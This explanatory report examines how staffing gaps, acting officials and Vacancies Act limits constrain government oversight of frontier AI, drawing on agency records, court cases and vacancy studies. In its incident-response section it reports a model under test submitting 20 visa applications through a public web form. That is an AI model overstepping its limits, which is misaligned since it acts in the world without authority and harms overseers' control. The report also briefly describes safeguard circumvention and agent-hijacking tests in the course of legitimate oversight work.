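# How staffing gaps and acting leadership limit government capacity to oversee frontier AI

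## What overseeing frontier AI requires, and which public bodies do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Since 2023, American, British and European authorities have set up offices to test these models, write rules for them and, in some places, punish companies that break the rules. Most of these offices are small, and several have worked with unfilled posts, a temporary head or too few technical staff. These gaps limit what a government can learn about a model and what it can do with that knowledge. Because the offices are new, most of the good evidence on how vacancies affect public agencies comes from older regulators in other fields, and it applies only partly to AI.

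The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier models by capability and sets no threshold for model size or training computing power. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology advances, so an office that oversees them needs staff who can judge which models currently qualify.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, allows a company to give the US government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners get it. During that time, officials must know what to ask the company, which abilities to test, how far to trust the results, and what the government may order if the results are bad. The order does not cover the last point, since it creates no licence or clearance that a company must obtain.

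Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department tried another route. It sent the AI company Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). In eighteen days, officials had to judge a disputed technical claim, find a statute that applied, draft an order and decide when to withdraw it.

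### Posts and the people in them

An agency's capacity is its ability to do its work, which requires enough people with the right skills, experience, authority, money and tools. A vacancy is a post without a permanent holder, even if an acting official is temporarily performing its duties. Acting officials also serve well below the top of an agency. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) presented its AI programmes in March, one of the three officials it introduced was an acting deputy associate director.

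In the United States, the president nominates people to Senate-confirmed posts and the Senate must approve them. A federal statute limits who may fill such a post in an acting capacity, and for how long. The under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency, holds a Senate-confirmed post. The director of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, does not, so the Commerce Department can fill that job without waiting for the Senate. Career staff are civil servants who, unlike political appointees, stay when governments change, and they hold much of an office's knowledge of past cases.

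### The four jobs

Oversight consists of writing rules, testing models, enforcing obligations and responding to incidents. An office that is good at one of these tasks can be bad at another, because they require staff with different skills.

Writing rules means turning concerns about models into requirements that companies can follow and courts can apply. Lawyers draft the rules and economists estimate what they will cost, but neither can say where a technical threshold should lie. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress that Executive Order 14409 applies to "covered frontier models" without defining them. The order leaves the threshold to classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The June letter to Anthropic had a similar gap. Export law covers "technology", roughly the information needed to develop,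 produce or use a particular item, and Mayer Brown noted that the letter did not identify any such items. The firm suggested that BIS could publish a general control once it had worked out which technical features of a model caused concern. Engineers would have to identify those features before lawyers could draft the control.

Testing is more specialised still. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves, including its dangerous abilities. Some evaluations are fairly routine, such as automated tests of programming, reasoning and mathematics. Others take much more work to build. NIST described how CAISI built a replica of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files and used it to study how an attacker might hijack an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Standard security tests often overstate how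 well a model withstands an attacker who adapts, so CAISI also built a program that searches for attacks and improves them over many rounds. This work requires machine-learning engineers and security specialists. Tests for chemical and biological dangers require chemists and biologists, whom an engineering office is unlikely to have, so CAISI has a taskforce that draws on experts from other parts of government, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health.

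Tests can also be wrong, so an office needs someone who can find the mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. This slightly overstates the director's control over the standard, since the order divides the design of the tests among several departments. But the director does decide which models meet it, and consults only other government officials before doing so.

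Enforcement needs technical staff as well as investigators and litigators, as Rozenshtein's account of the Anthropic dispute shows. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said that the method was narrow, that it exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. Lawyers can't settle that disagreement on their own. Technical staff have to reproduce the attack, run it against the other models and compare the results, preferably before the letter goes out.

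Responding to incidents is the least developed job. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The disclosure came about five months after the first application. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that the department had processed none of them. In a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, a White House task force then declared incident reporting mandatory for all AI companies, but it named no penalty or means of enforcement. Even a well-drafted duty to report would do little without staff who can receive the reports, read a company's logs, establish whether the activity has stopped and warn anyone else who is exposed. They may have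 to do this over a weekend.

Each job also needs a head who can make commitments on the office's behalf. Engineers can report an alarming test result, but someone with authority has to sign an agreement with a company, set a deadline, accept or reject an offer to fix the problem, and defend the decision to a minister or a court. The Commerce Secretary signed the June letter personally.

### Who can compel a company

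CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) depend on companies' consent to test their models. CAISI is part of NIST, which is in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's March account listed agreements with three leading AI developers. These agreements give CAISI access to models before and after release and waive the companies' terms of service so its testers can try to break the safeguards. CAISI cannot demand a model from a developer that declines to sign, delay a release, or fine anyone. UK AISI, a British government body that also tests frontier models, has similarly limited powers and cannot punish companies. It works with CAISI under a separate agreement.

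A testing body that relies on developers' consent can do more than one might expect, because developers have their own reasons to want skilled outsiders to attack a model before criminals do. But this reliance gives companies a say in who tests their models and what the testers examine. The Congressional Research Service observed that NIST's early agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. It expected similar gaps under Executive Order 14409 if major developers do not participate.

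The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has the strongest powers written specifically for AI models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the powers that the Act gives it from 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that includes source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the maximum for refusing information or access is 1% or €7.5 million. The nearest precedent, the Digital Services Act, suggests that fines may be slow. The Commission began enforcing it against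 large online platforms in 2023 and opened several cases within months, but none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year.

BIS writes and enforces American export controls, including those on AI chips. It can compel a company quickly with an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department used in June. The letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on one named company, without the public consultation that a regulation normally needs. This power is well established for chips but in doubt for access to a model that runs on the company's own servers, as both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown argued. BIS told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. One of Anthropic's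 customers has sued to overturn the June letter. S&P Global reported that the head of BIS, Under Secretary Kessler, expected more rules on model releases, while Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer at all.

In the United States, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury noted, and both states leave it to their attorneys general to sue companies that break them. An attorney general's office has many lawyers and an independent political base, but it seldom has anyone who can evaluate a model. Its powers may also shrink, because a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

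Legal power and technical skill are thus held by different bodies. CAISI and UK AISI test AI models but cannot issue orders. BIS and the attorneys general can issue orders or sue, but must get much of their technical judgement from elsewhere. Only the AI Office is responsible for both testing and enforcement, which makes its staff shortages matter more.

### Three shortages, and a choice

An oversight body can be short of capacity in different ways. It may lack a permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent head. Testing can continue without one, at least for a while, but it becomes harder to get decisions that bind the office. A body may also have a permanent head but too few staff, so that it does its work properly but doesn't do enough of it. Christoph thought this was the AI Office's main difficulty, because the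 unit that oversees the riskiest models is small for its mandate.

An office can also fill every post and still lack the skill it needs. The European Commission's *European AI Office* puts the staff at more than 125, but that total includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants as well as technology specialists, so it doesn't show how many could run an evaluation. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argued that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise that governments currently struggle to supply. The World Internet Conference reviewed 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. The review used only public information, which shows whether an office has been founded far better than it shows how able its engineers are,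 so the true gap could be wider or narrower.

The remedy depends on which shortage an office has. A minister can end a leadership vacancy with one appointment. Hiring more staff takes money and months of recruitment, and scarce specialists may not accept government pay however many posts the office advertises. The shortages also make each other worse. An office without a permanent head may find it harder to secure a budget and recruit good engineers.

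A government may also choose not to oversee frontier AI, which can look like a staff shortage from outside. CAISI stopped publishing its research in 2026, and *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports that the administration had told it to stop. An observer who knew only that the centre was tiny and had no permanent head would probably have blamed those facts instead. The administration also decided not to enforce a 2025 BIS rule on the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and more inspectors would not have changed that. An apparent shortage may also mean that the work has moved to another body. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would go to the White House. The centre would lose three staff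 even if they kept doing the same work.

Secrecy makes the causes harder to separate. The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when this was reported.

*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework is not public, so outsiders cannot check how many people the tests require or whether the agencies have them. Informal arrangements have the same effect because they need not appear in any budget or organisation chart. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

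Governments can also choose to delay rules partly because they lack the means to apply them. Gardhouse and colleagues record that in 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, including some that courts and schools use, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Part of the reason was that technical standards and the arrangements for checking that systems comply were not ready, and the Commission's original proposal had tied the delay to their readiness.

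## What an acting official may lawfully do, and for how long

American law regulates the lack of a permanent head more closely than any other shortage that can weaken an oversight body. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, usually called the Vacancies Act, is the main statute on acting service in Senate-confirmed posts. Courts have usually held that a lawful acting official has all the powers of a permanent one, so an acting head of BIS could sign whatever a confirmed head could. Legal problems arise when an acting official was not eligible to serve or has stayed past the time limit.

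### Who may step in

The Act applies when a confirmed official "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job. That wording does not mention firing, and some lawyers have argued that a president who fires an official cannot then use the Act to fill the vacancy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026) treats the question as open, but notes that the wording is broad and does not exclude firings.

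Three groups of people may then serve. The "first assistant", normally the top deputy, takes over automatically. Only the president may choose someone else, either a person the Senate has already confirmed for a different post or a senior employee of the same agency. That employee must have worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy, at a pay rate of at least GS-15, the top grade of the general federal scale.

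The 90-day rule matters for a technical agency because it shuts out newcomers. If the director of NIST resigned, the president could not hire an engineer from an AI company and make them acting director a week later. One apparent way around the rule is to appoint the newcomer as first assistant after the vacancy arises, so that they become acting director through that post. The executive branch has regarded this as lawful since 2001, but several courts have recently disagreed.

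Someone the president nominates for the permanent job usually cannot serve in it as an acting official while the nomination is pending. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. SW General* (2017) that this bar applies to all three groups of people eligible to be acting officials. Some first assistants are exempt, including, according to *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, nominees the Senate has already confirmed as first assistant. Otherwise, a president who nominates an acting head for the permanent job may have to move them out of the acting role.

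### Counting the days

An acting official may serve for 210 days from the date of the vacancy. Replacing the acting official does not restart the count. New presidents get more time because they have many posts to fill at once. If a post is empty on inauguration day or falls vacant within the next 60 days, the count starts 90 days later, for a total of 300 days. For posts that were empty when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the period ran to 16 November 2025.

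If the holder of a Senate-confirmed post leaves on 20 July 2026, the 210-day limit ends on 15 February 2027, or on 14 February if 20 July counts as the first day. If the Senate is not in session on the last day, the deadline moves to the second day on which it is next in session and receiving nominations. The 14th is a Sunday and the 15th is a public holiday, so the deadline would probably fall slightly later.

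While a first or second nomination is before the Senate, someone may act in the post however long the Senate takes. Lawyers sometimes call this a pause, but the original 210 days keep running and no longer limit the acting official's service. If the president nominates someone on 1 February 2027 and withdraws the name on 1 June, a new 210-day period begins and runs to 28 December. A second nomination on 1 September, withdrawn on 1 December, would start a final period ending on 28 June 2028. The post could have an acting head for almost two years without the Senate approving anyone. A third nomination would not extend that time.

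The president can also revive acting service after it has lapsed by sending the Senate a nomination, which makes the 210-day limit weaker than it looks. If the president had sent no nomination until 3 May 2027, nobody could have acted between the February deadline and that day, but acting service could then have resumed. Six federal appeals courts have accepted this reading of the law, all in cases about the Social Security Administration.

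Some agencies also have their own succession statutes. One allows the deputy secretary of labor to perform the secretary's duties until a successor takes office, and trial courts have let a deputy rely on it beyond 210 days.

### When time runs out

After the last permitted day, the post must remain vacant. If someone without authority then performs one of its duties, the act has "no force or effect", and no other official can make it valid by approving it afterwards. This seldom brings an agency to a halt, because the rule applies only to duties that a statute or regulation requires that officer, "and only that officer", to perform. If the vacant post is a subordinate one, the head of the agency can perform even those duties.

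Everything else can usually be delegated to another official, who uses the post's powers without holding the post or the acting title. Such officials often sign as "performing the duties of" the vacant post. Agencies use delegation as a substitute for acting service, according to the Congressional Research Service, which cites a 2019 report by Stanford law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell for the Administrative Conference of the United States. Some agencies have standing delegations of particular duties, while others pass on all of a post's duties when it falls vacant.

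Courts disagree about how much this allows. On the narrower reading, the penalty does not apply to any duty that the agency could have delegated, even if it did not do so. Several appeals courts, GAO and the executive branch have taken this view. The penalty then covers very little, because courts generally presume that officials may delegate. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears patent cases, admitted in *Arthrex v. Smith & Nephew* (2022) that the Act's scope became "vanishingly small", but thought the text required this. It upheld an official's refusal to rehear a patent case while the top post was vacant, because deciding such requests was a delegable duty.

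Some trial judges read the Act more broadly. They treat a duty as covered if a statute or regulation gives it to one officer alone, unless the agency has properly assigned it to someone else too. An agency can't avoid this by rewriting its regulations once the post is empty, because the Act also covers any regulatory duty that existed during the 180 days before the vacancy. On this reading, an agency must delegate duties before an officer leaves if it wants the work to continue.

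It can be hard to tell whether a duty can be delegated. In 2019 a California court considered a decision by a deputy at the Interior Department to take land into trust for a Native American tribe. The deputy had served as acting assistant secretary until the 210 days ran out, then returned to his old title and signed the decision under a delegation. No regulation expressly forbade this, but the regulations made a decision final only if the assistant secretary signed it, and let people appeal one that a deputy signed. The judge concluded that only the assistant secretary had the power to make final decisions.

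### Who enforces the limits

Nothing in the Act expressly removes an official who stays too long. Agencies must report vacancies to Congress and to GAO, and GAO must tell Congress if it finds that someone has overstayed. Such a finding can work through embarrassment. In March 2018 GAO reported that Nancy Berryhill, the acting head of Social Security, had exceeded the limit, and a House subcommittee held a hearing the next day. Berryhill soon gave up the acting title but went on signing documents as a deputy commissioner performing the duties "not reserved to the Commissioner".

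Agencies continue to violate the Act. On 17 September 2026 GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* reported a violation involving the inspector general of the Commerce Department, which contains NIST, BIS and CAISI. Two weeks later GAO reported another at the Institute of Education Sciences. The sanction can be weak, as in the Commerce case, because the Act exempts inspectors general and a few other officials from the "no force or effect" rule.

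For most posts, the effective sanction for unlawful acting service is a lawsuit by someone the agency's action has harmed. If a decision harms nobody enough to give them standing to sue, or if everyone affected prefers to stay on good terms with the agency, an acting official may serve unlawfully for months without a court considering the matter.

### Boards and missing quorums

The Act does not let a president install acting members on the multi-member boards that govern independent agencies, and a first assistant cannot vote in place of a missing member. Such a board normally needs a quorum, a minimum number of members, to make binding decisions, but its staff may continue work that the board has already delegated.

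The National Labor Relations Board kept deciding cases after falling to two of its five members. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the board needed at least three, which put hundreds of decisions in doubt. Agencies may now lose their quorums more easily, because the Court held in June 2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*).

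A president also cannot safely fill board vacancies by naming acting members outside the Act. In 2025 and 2026, two trial courts in Washington rejected attempts to place acting members on the boards of two small foreign-aid foundations. The government argued that the Act's penalty did not apply to boards because the Act excludes them, but the judges disagreed and applied the penalty.

An agency led by a single administrator is therefore more robust when appointments are slow. The four American posts discussed below each have one holder, but a future AI commission with several members would be more exposed to vacancies.

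### What the courts have struck down, and why

Between August 2020 and January 2021, courts concluded in six opinions that the Department of Homeland Security had installed an acting secretary improperly because it had departed from its own order of succession. In another 2020 case, a Montana judge ruled against the government after it had used 32 successive temporary orders over three years to run the Bureau of Land Management without a confirmed director.

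The largest recent group of cases concerns US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district. The attorney general can appoint an interim one for 120 days. Sigal Chattah, the interim US attorney in Nevada, needed the approval of the local federal judges to stay longer, as the Cato Institute's *United States v. Jackson* explains. The administration did not wait for that approval. *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* (Sheehan, 2026) recounts how she resigned just before her term expired, became first assistant in the same office, and then claimed the acting post under the Vacancies Act.

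Courts have rejected this manoeuvre in several states. The Third Circuit was the first appeals court to do so, on 1 December 2025, in the case of Alina Habba in New Jersey. The judges reasoned that the Act refers to "the" first assistant, meaning the person in that job when the vacancy arises. Otherwise, an administration could appoint almost anyone as first assistant and largely avoid the limits on whom the president may choose. Habba resigned after the ruling, and the government asked for a rehearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Asks Full Third Circuit to Allow Habba Appointment* (2026).

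The Third Circuit also rejected the government's fallback argument that Habba could run the office by delegation. The judges held that the attorney general may delegate some of a US attorney's powers, but that delegating all of them to one person in effect makes that person the US attorney. Under the Act, a department head's general power to delegate does not override the limits on acting service. A trial judge in New Jersey later applied the same reasoning when the Justice Department split the job among three officials.

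In August 2026 the Ninth and Second Circuits also ruled against the government, in the cases from Nevada and New York. The administration has asked the Supreme Court to step in. In the New York case, Sauer, Duva and colleagues ask in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether someone who becomes first assistant after the vacancy arises can serve as the acting official, and whether someone who is not the acting official can receive all of a post's delegable, non-exclusive duties. The government argues that administrations of both parties have used later-appointed first assistants as acting officials for 25 years without serious objection. Sheehan reported that both cases were on the list for the justices' private conference on 4 December.

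The government's argument from past practice is somewhat persuasive, and the Federal Circuit's 2022 decision supports the government's position on delegation. Other judges have looked for a compromise. In January 2026, a judge in New Mexico rejected an order that merely named a new first assistant, but accepted a later, limited delegation of particular duties. This suggests that an agency whose head has left can delegate powers fairly safely if it lists them and leaves out those that belong only to the vacant post.

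These cases involve prosecutors and depend partly on a statute that applies only to them. The argument over first assistants applies more readily to other agencies because it rests on the general Act. In March 2026, a trial court had already used similar reasoning against the acting chief executive of the US Agency for Global Media, which runs international broadcasters, and held the official's actions void. In Stanford Law School's September 2026 podcast *Who Fills In When Federal Jobs Are Vacant?*, O'Connell discussed what the recent decisions could mean for other agencies.

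Challengers have had less success arguing from the Constitution, which requires Senate approval for the most senior officers. The Supreme Court held in 1898 that a subordinate could do a superior's job "for a limited time, and under special and temporary conditions". Lower courts have relied on that decision to uphold acting service under the Vacancies Act, though how long a "limited time" can last remains unsettled.

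### The American posts that matter for AI

Three of the four main posts require Senate approval. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect important computer systems from attack.

| Post | Who appoints the holder | Does the Act's time limit apply? | Who can use the post's exclusive powers if nobody may act |
|---|---|---|---|
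| Director of NIST | President, with Senate approval | Yes | Commerce Secretary |
| Under secretary who heads BIS | President, with Senate approval | Yes | Commerce Secretary |
| Director of CISA | President, with Senate approval | Yes | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Director of CAISI | Commerce Department | No | Does not arise |

BIS has a permanent head, Under Secretary Kessler, so the Act's time limit on acting service does not currently apply there. It does not apply to CAISI's vacant directorship either, because the Act does not cover that post. The Commerce Department could leave the post empty or keep a temporary director in it indefinitely. It could also give the job to an outsider whom the 90-day rule would bar from serving as acting director of NIST.

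For a Senate-confirmed post, the deadline gives the president some reason to nominate someone, and GAO must tell Congress about any overstay it finds. The Act creates no similar pressure for CAISI, which has no such deadline. A company would also have little to challenge in court, since the centre issues no orders.

### What an AI company could gain by suing

To sue, a company would need an injury, such as a refused licence, a fine or an order to withdraw a model. It would then have to show that the official who signed had no right to act and no valid delegation. In a court that takes the narrow view, it would also have to show that nobody else could lawfully perform the duty. Such a challenge to the June letter to Anthropic would have failed because the Commerce Secretary, a confirmed department head, signed it personally. Any department can protect an important order in the same way if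 its secretary has the time and is willing to take responsibility.

Some CISA subpoenas would be easier to challenge. Federal law lets the agency's director issue them but provides that this authority "may not be delegated". If an acting director who had overstayed the limit sent one to an AI company after a cyberattack, it would probably be void even on the narrow reading of the Act, and no later director could approve it. But a lawful acting director could issue a new one, and it seems the Homeland Security Secretary could too while the post was vacant.

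Courts have ordered different remedies when an official was serving unlawfully. In the New York case, the Second Circuit's ruling stopped the investigations behind the subpoenas to the office of the state's attorney general, Letitia James (Hausmann 2026, *Acting U.S. attorney was serving illegally when he subpoenaed Letitia James*). In 2025 a trial court in Virginia went further and treated everything an unlawfully appointed US attorney had done as void from the start. The judge in Nevada only barred Chattah from the defendants' cases and left the indictments standing. Where the Act's own penalty does not apply, courts may ask whether the defect did the challenger any real harm, and may let a properly appointed official approve the decision afterwards.

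Even a company that wins completely may face the same decision again. The ban on later approval stops an agency from re-signing a void decision, but a lawful official can consider the matter afresh and reach the same conclusion. The company's main gain would be time, which can be worth a lot when a new model replaces the old one within months. But lawsuits also take time. In the New York case, more than seven months passed between the trial court's ruling in January 2026 and the appeal court's in August, whereas the restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days. A company challenging an order that short would benefit only if a judge suspended it almost immediately.

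## What long leadership vacancies do to an agency's work

An agency may work less well under an acting head, even though a lawful acting head can sign almost anything that a confirmed head can. Until recently, researchers had little evidence beyond case studies. Two studies of the first Trump administration now compare dozens of agencies, and in both, senior officials rated agencies lower when they had gone longer without a confirmed head. Neither study can prove that the vacancies caused the difference, and both rely on a survey from 2020, before governments set up offices to test frontier AI.

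### How common vacancies are

In *Vacant Offices*, O'Connell (2009) examined most Senate-confirmed posts in cabinet departments and single-headed agencies from 1977 to 2005. On average, 15% to 25% of these posts had neither a confirmed official nor a recess appointee (someone the president installs while the Senate is away). O'Connell (2022) told a Senate committee that the vacancy problem had worsened since then.

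Kinane (2021), in *Control without Confirmation*, took yearly snapshots of posts in 15 departments from 1977 to 2016. In an earlier draft covering one year fewer (Kinane, 2019), about 80% of the 10,331 snapshots showed a confirmed official, 10% an interim official and 9% nobody. O'Connell (2025) points out that other officials were almost certainly doing many of the apparently empty jobs by delegation.

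More recent figures are higher. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, reported in *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024) that 30% or more of cabinet-department leadership jobs lack a confirmed appointee at any given time. It also found that more than 80 posts across the executive branch had been vacant for over half of the period from 2009 to 2023.

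Presidents often take longer to nominate officials than the Senate takes to confirm them. Between 1987 and 2005, presidents took an average of 301 days to nominate the heads of agencies outside the cabinet, and the Senate took 82 days to confirm them, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. But in the most extreme cases, more than 20 posts have had no confirmed holder since 2016, and the Partnership attributes most of those vacancies to Senate inaction.

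### Why people wait

When Kathleen McGettigan became acting director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in January 2021, the agency had a long-standing backlog of retirement claims from federal employees. Its staff processed every claim by hand in a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) uses this backlog to explain how a vacancy could hold back an agency even when the acting head is good at the job.

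McGettigan, a career executive with long experience of OPM, knew she would serve only until the Senate confirmed someone else. It confirmed Kiran Ahuja in June. Automating the claims would have required a difficult procurement and the cooperation of hundreds of agencies, which nobody could have managed in five months. An acting head in that position has more reason to keep the existing programmes running than to start such a project.

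Even if McGettigan had started it, career staff would have known that the next director might care more about data security, or might prefer to hire more claims processors rather than change the computers. Either choice could have wasted months of their work. An acting head has few ways to overcome the caution this uncertainty creates, because someone who will soon leave can't credibly promise to reward effort or punish foot-dragging. A long vacancy can also lower morale if staff conclude that neither the president nor the Senate thinks their work matters.

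People outside the agency also had reason to wait and see whether the next director wanted the same plan. Congress might have had to provide money and amend civil service law, and other agencies would have had to change how they collected and sent their records. Unions and non-profit groups would have had to support the plan in public.

This example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, since Richardson and colleagues give no evidence that McGettigan considered automation and held back. But the short tenures of acting heads fit their account. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis 2022) found that acting agency heads in the first Trump administration served for 10 to 11 months on average, and most commonly for about three months, while confirmed heads averaged 21 to 22 months. Even an acting head who stays for years may be unable to plan that far ahead. Loren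 Sweatt ran the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for 11 quarters while the president repeatedly nominated someone else, who could have taken over at any time.

Older case studies describe similar delays. O'Connell's 2025 review cites research on the Federal Emergency Management Agency, where the wait for confirmed leaders slowed work on a national plan for catastrophic hurricanes. Officials were unprepared and uncoordinated when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Another scholar examined 41 government failures between 2001 and 2014 and concluded that vacancies and appointment delays had contributed to eight of them. These cases show that vacancies can contribute to failures, but they leave out agencies that coped well without a confirmed head.

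### How officials rated other agencies

Richardson and colleagues needed a measure that would work for both a cemetery service and an intelligence agency, so they used the opinions of other officials. In 2020, with the Partnership for Public Service and other academics, they sent a survey to 16,232 political appointees and senior career managers, and 1,485 (9.1%) completed it. Respondents named the three agencies they worked with most, then rated how well those three and two others carried out their missions, from 1 ("not at all effective") to 5 ("very effective").

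Almost 1,400 people gave 4,555 ratings. A statistical model combined these into one score for each agency, correcting for some people rating more generously than others and giving extra weight to those who worked closely with the agency. The 142 agencies with enough ratings scored between −1.96 and 1.41, with an average near zero and a standard deviation of 0.78. The National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health scored near the top, and OPM scored near the bottom.

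The researchers then identified the Senate-confirmed post closest to each agency and counted how many months it lacked a confirmed holder between 20 January 2017 and 22 June 2020. The longest possible vacancy was therefore 42 months, and the actual average was 18.

Agencies with long vacancies may differ from others in ways that also affect performance. The main model, which covers 125 agencies, therefore controls for several such differences:

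- whether the agency's department handled one of President Trump's campaign priorities;
- whether officials regarded the agency as liberal or conservative;
- how skilled they had thought its workforce was under President Obama;
- whether it was a whole department, an independent commission or part of the president's own office;
- whether the vacant post headed the agency itself or sat above it;
- how many people had served in the post.

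With these held constant, each year of vacancy was associated with a score 0.14 lower, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Among the 101 agencies whose own head needs Senate confirmation, the figure was 0.17. The difference for one year is modest, but a post that was vacant for the whole 42 months was associated with a score about 0.50 lower. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average agency to about the bottom quarter.

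Staff skill appears to matter at least as much. In the same model, a one-point difference in workforce skill was associated with a 0.55-point difference in performance. Piper and Lewis report a standard deviation of 0.70 for skill ratings in their slightly different sample, so a typical difference in skill would correspond to about 0.39 points of performance, more than the straight-line estimate for two years of vacancy. This comparison may overstate the importance of skill, because senior officials supplied both ratings and an agency's general reputation could have influenced both. Still, a lack of skilled engineers may be a bigger problem for an office than a vacant top job.

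### The damage seems to slow down

Richardson and colleagues also fitted a curve, which, unlike a straight line, allows the harm from each additional month of vacancy to change over time. The change in an agency's score is −0.029 times the number of months vacant, plus 0.0004 times the square of that number. The predicted change is about −0.29 at 12 months, −0.47 at 24 months and −0.53 at 36 months. The first year therefore accounts for more than half of the loss over three years, and the third year for only about 0.06.

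| Months vacant | Straight line, 125 agencies | Curve, 125 agencies | Curve, 101 agencies whose own head needs confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.14 | −0.29 | −0.37 |
| 24 | −0.29 | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| 36 | −0.43 | −0.53 | −0.68 |

The later figures are less exact because the published coefficients are rounded, and squaring the months magnifies the rounding error. A coefficient printed as 0.0004 could be between 0.00035 and 0.00045. Allowing for rounding in both coefficients, the loss at 36 months could be between 0.44 and 0.61, and the low point of the curve could fall between about 32 and 42 months. Richardson and colleagues see "suggestive evidence" that a very long vacancy might eventually help an agency, but their data stop at 42 months, so they have almost no observations of a recovery.

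They suggest the curve flattens because people adjust. After several failed nominations, staff and outsiders may start to treat the acting head as the real one, and the acting head may finally take on a long project. Another possible explanation is that presidents leave a post vacant for a whole term mainly where the agency can manage without a confirmed head. The curve would then flatten even if no agency had adapted.

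Scores were also lower when vacancies came late in the period than when they came early. Recent vacancies may do more harm, or respondents may have remembered them better.

### What officials said about their own agencies

Piper and Lewis used different answers from the same survey, executives' ratings of their own agencies. They averaged the ratings for 77 agencies whose heads need Senate confirmation. The agencies averaged 3.92 on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Depending on the controls, each year of vacancy was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower, and a vacancy lasting the full 42 months with a rating 0.25 to 0.46 points lower.

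Piper and Lewis summarise this as a drop of about one standard deviation after three to four years, which is the upper end of their range. The lower end, about half a standard deviation, comes from a model with no controls and isn't statistically significant. Richardson and colleagues' estimate for a full 42 months is between the two, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

Insiders and outsiders broadly agree, which is reassuring, but the two studies aren't independent because they share a survey, a record of vacancies and two authors. Their results also differ on whether the decline flattens. Piper and Lewis tested for a curve in their smaller sample and could not reject a straight line, so the flattening is less certain than the overall decline.

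Piper and Lewis could also test the explanations for the decline, because the survey asked about each on a scale from 0 to 4. Executives at agencies with longer vacancies were less likely to agree that their agency was "investing now to enable our future success". The paper describes this as a fall of about a standard deviation after two or three years, but its coefficient implies roughly half that after three. Satisfaction with the agency fell by a similar amount. The sense of urgency hardly changed, so there is little sign that people stopped working hard on their immediate tasks.

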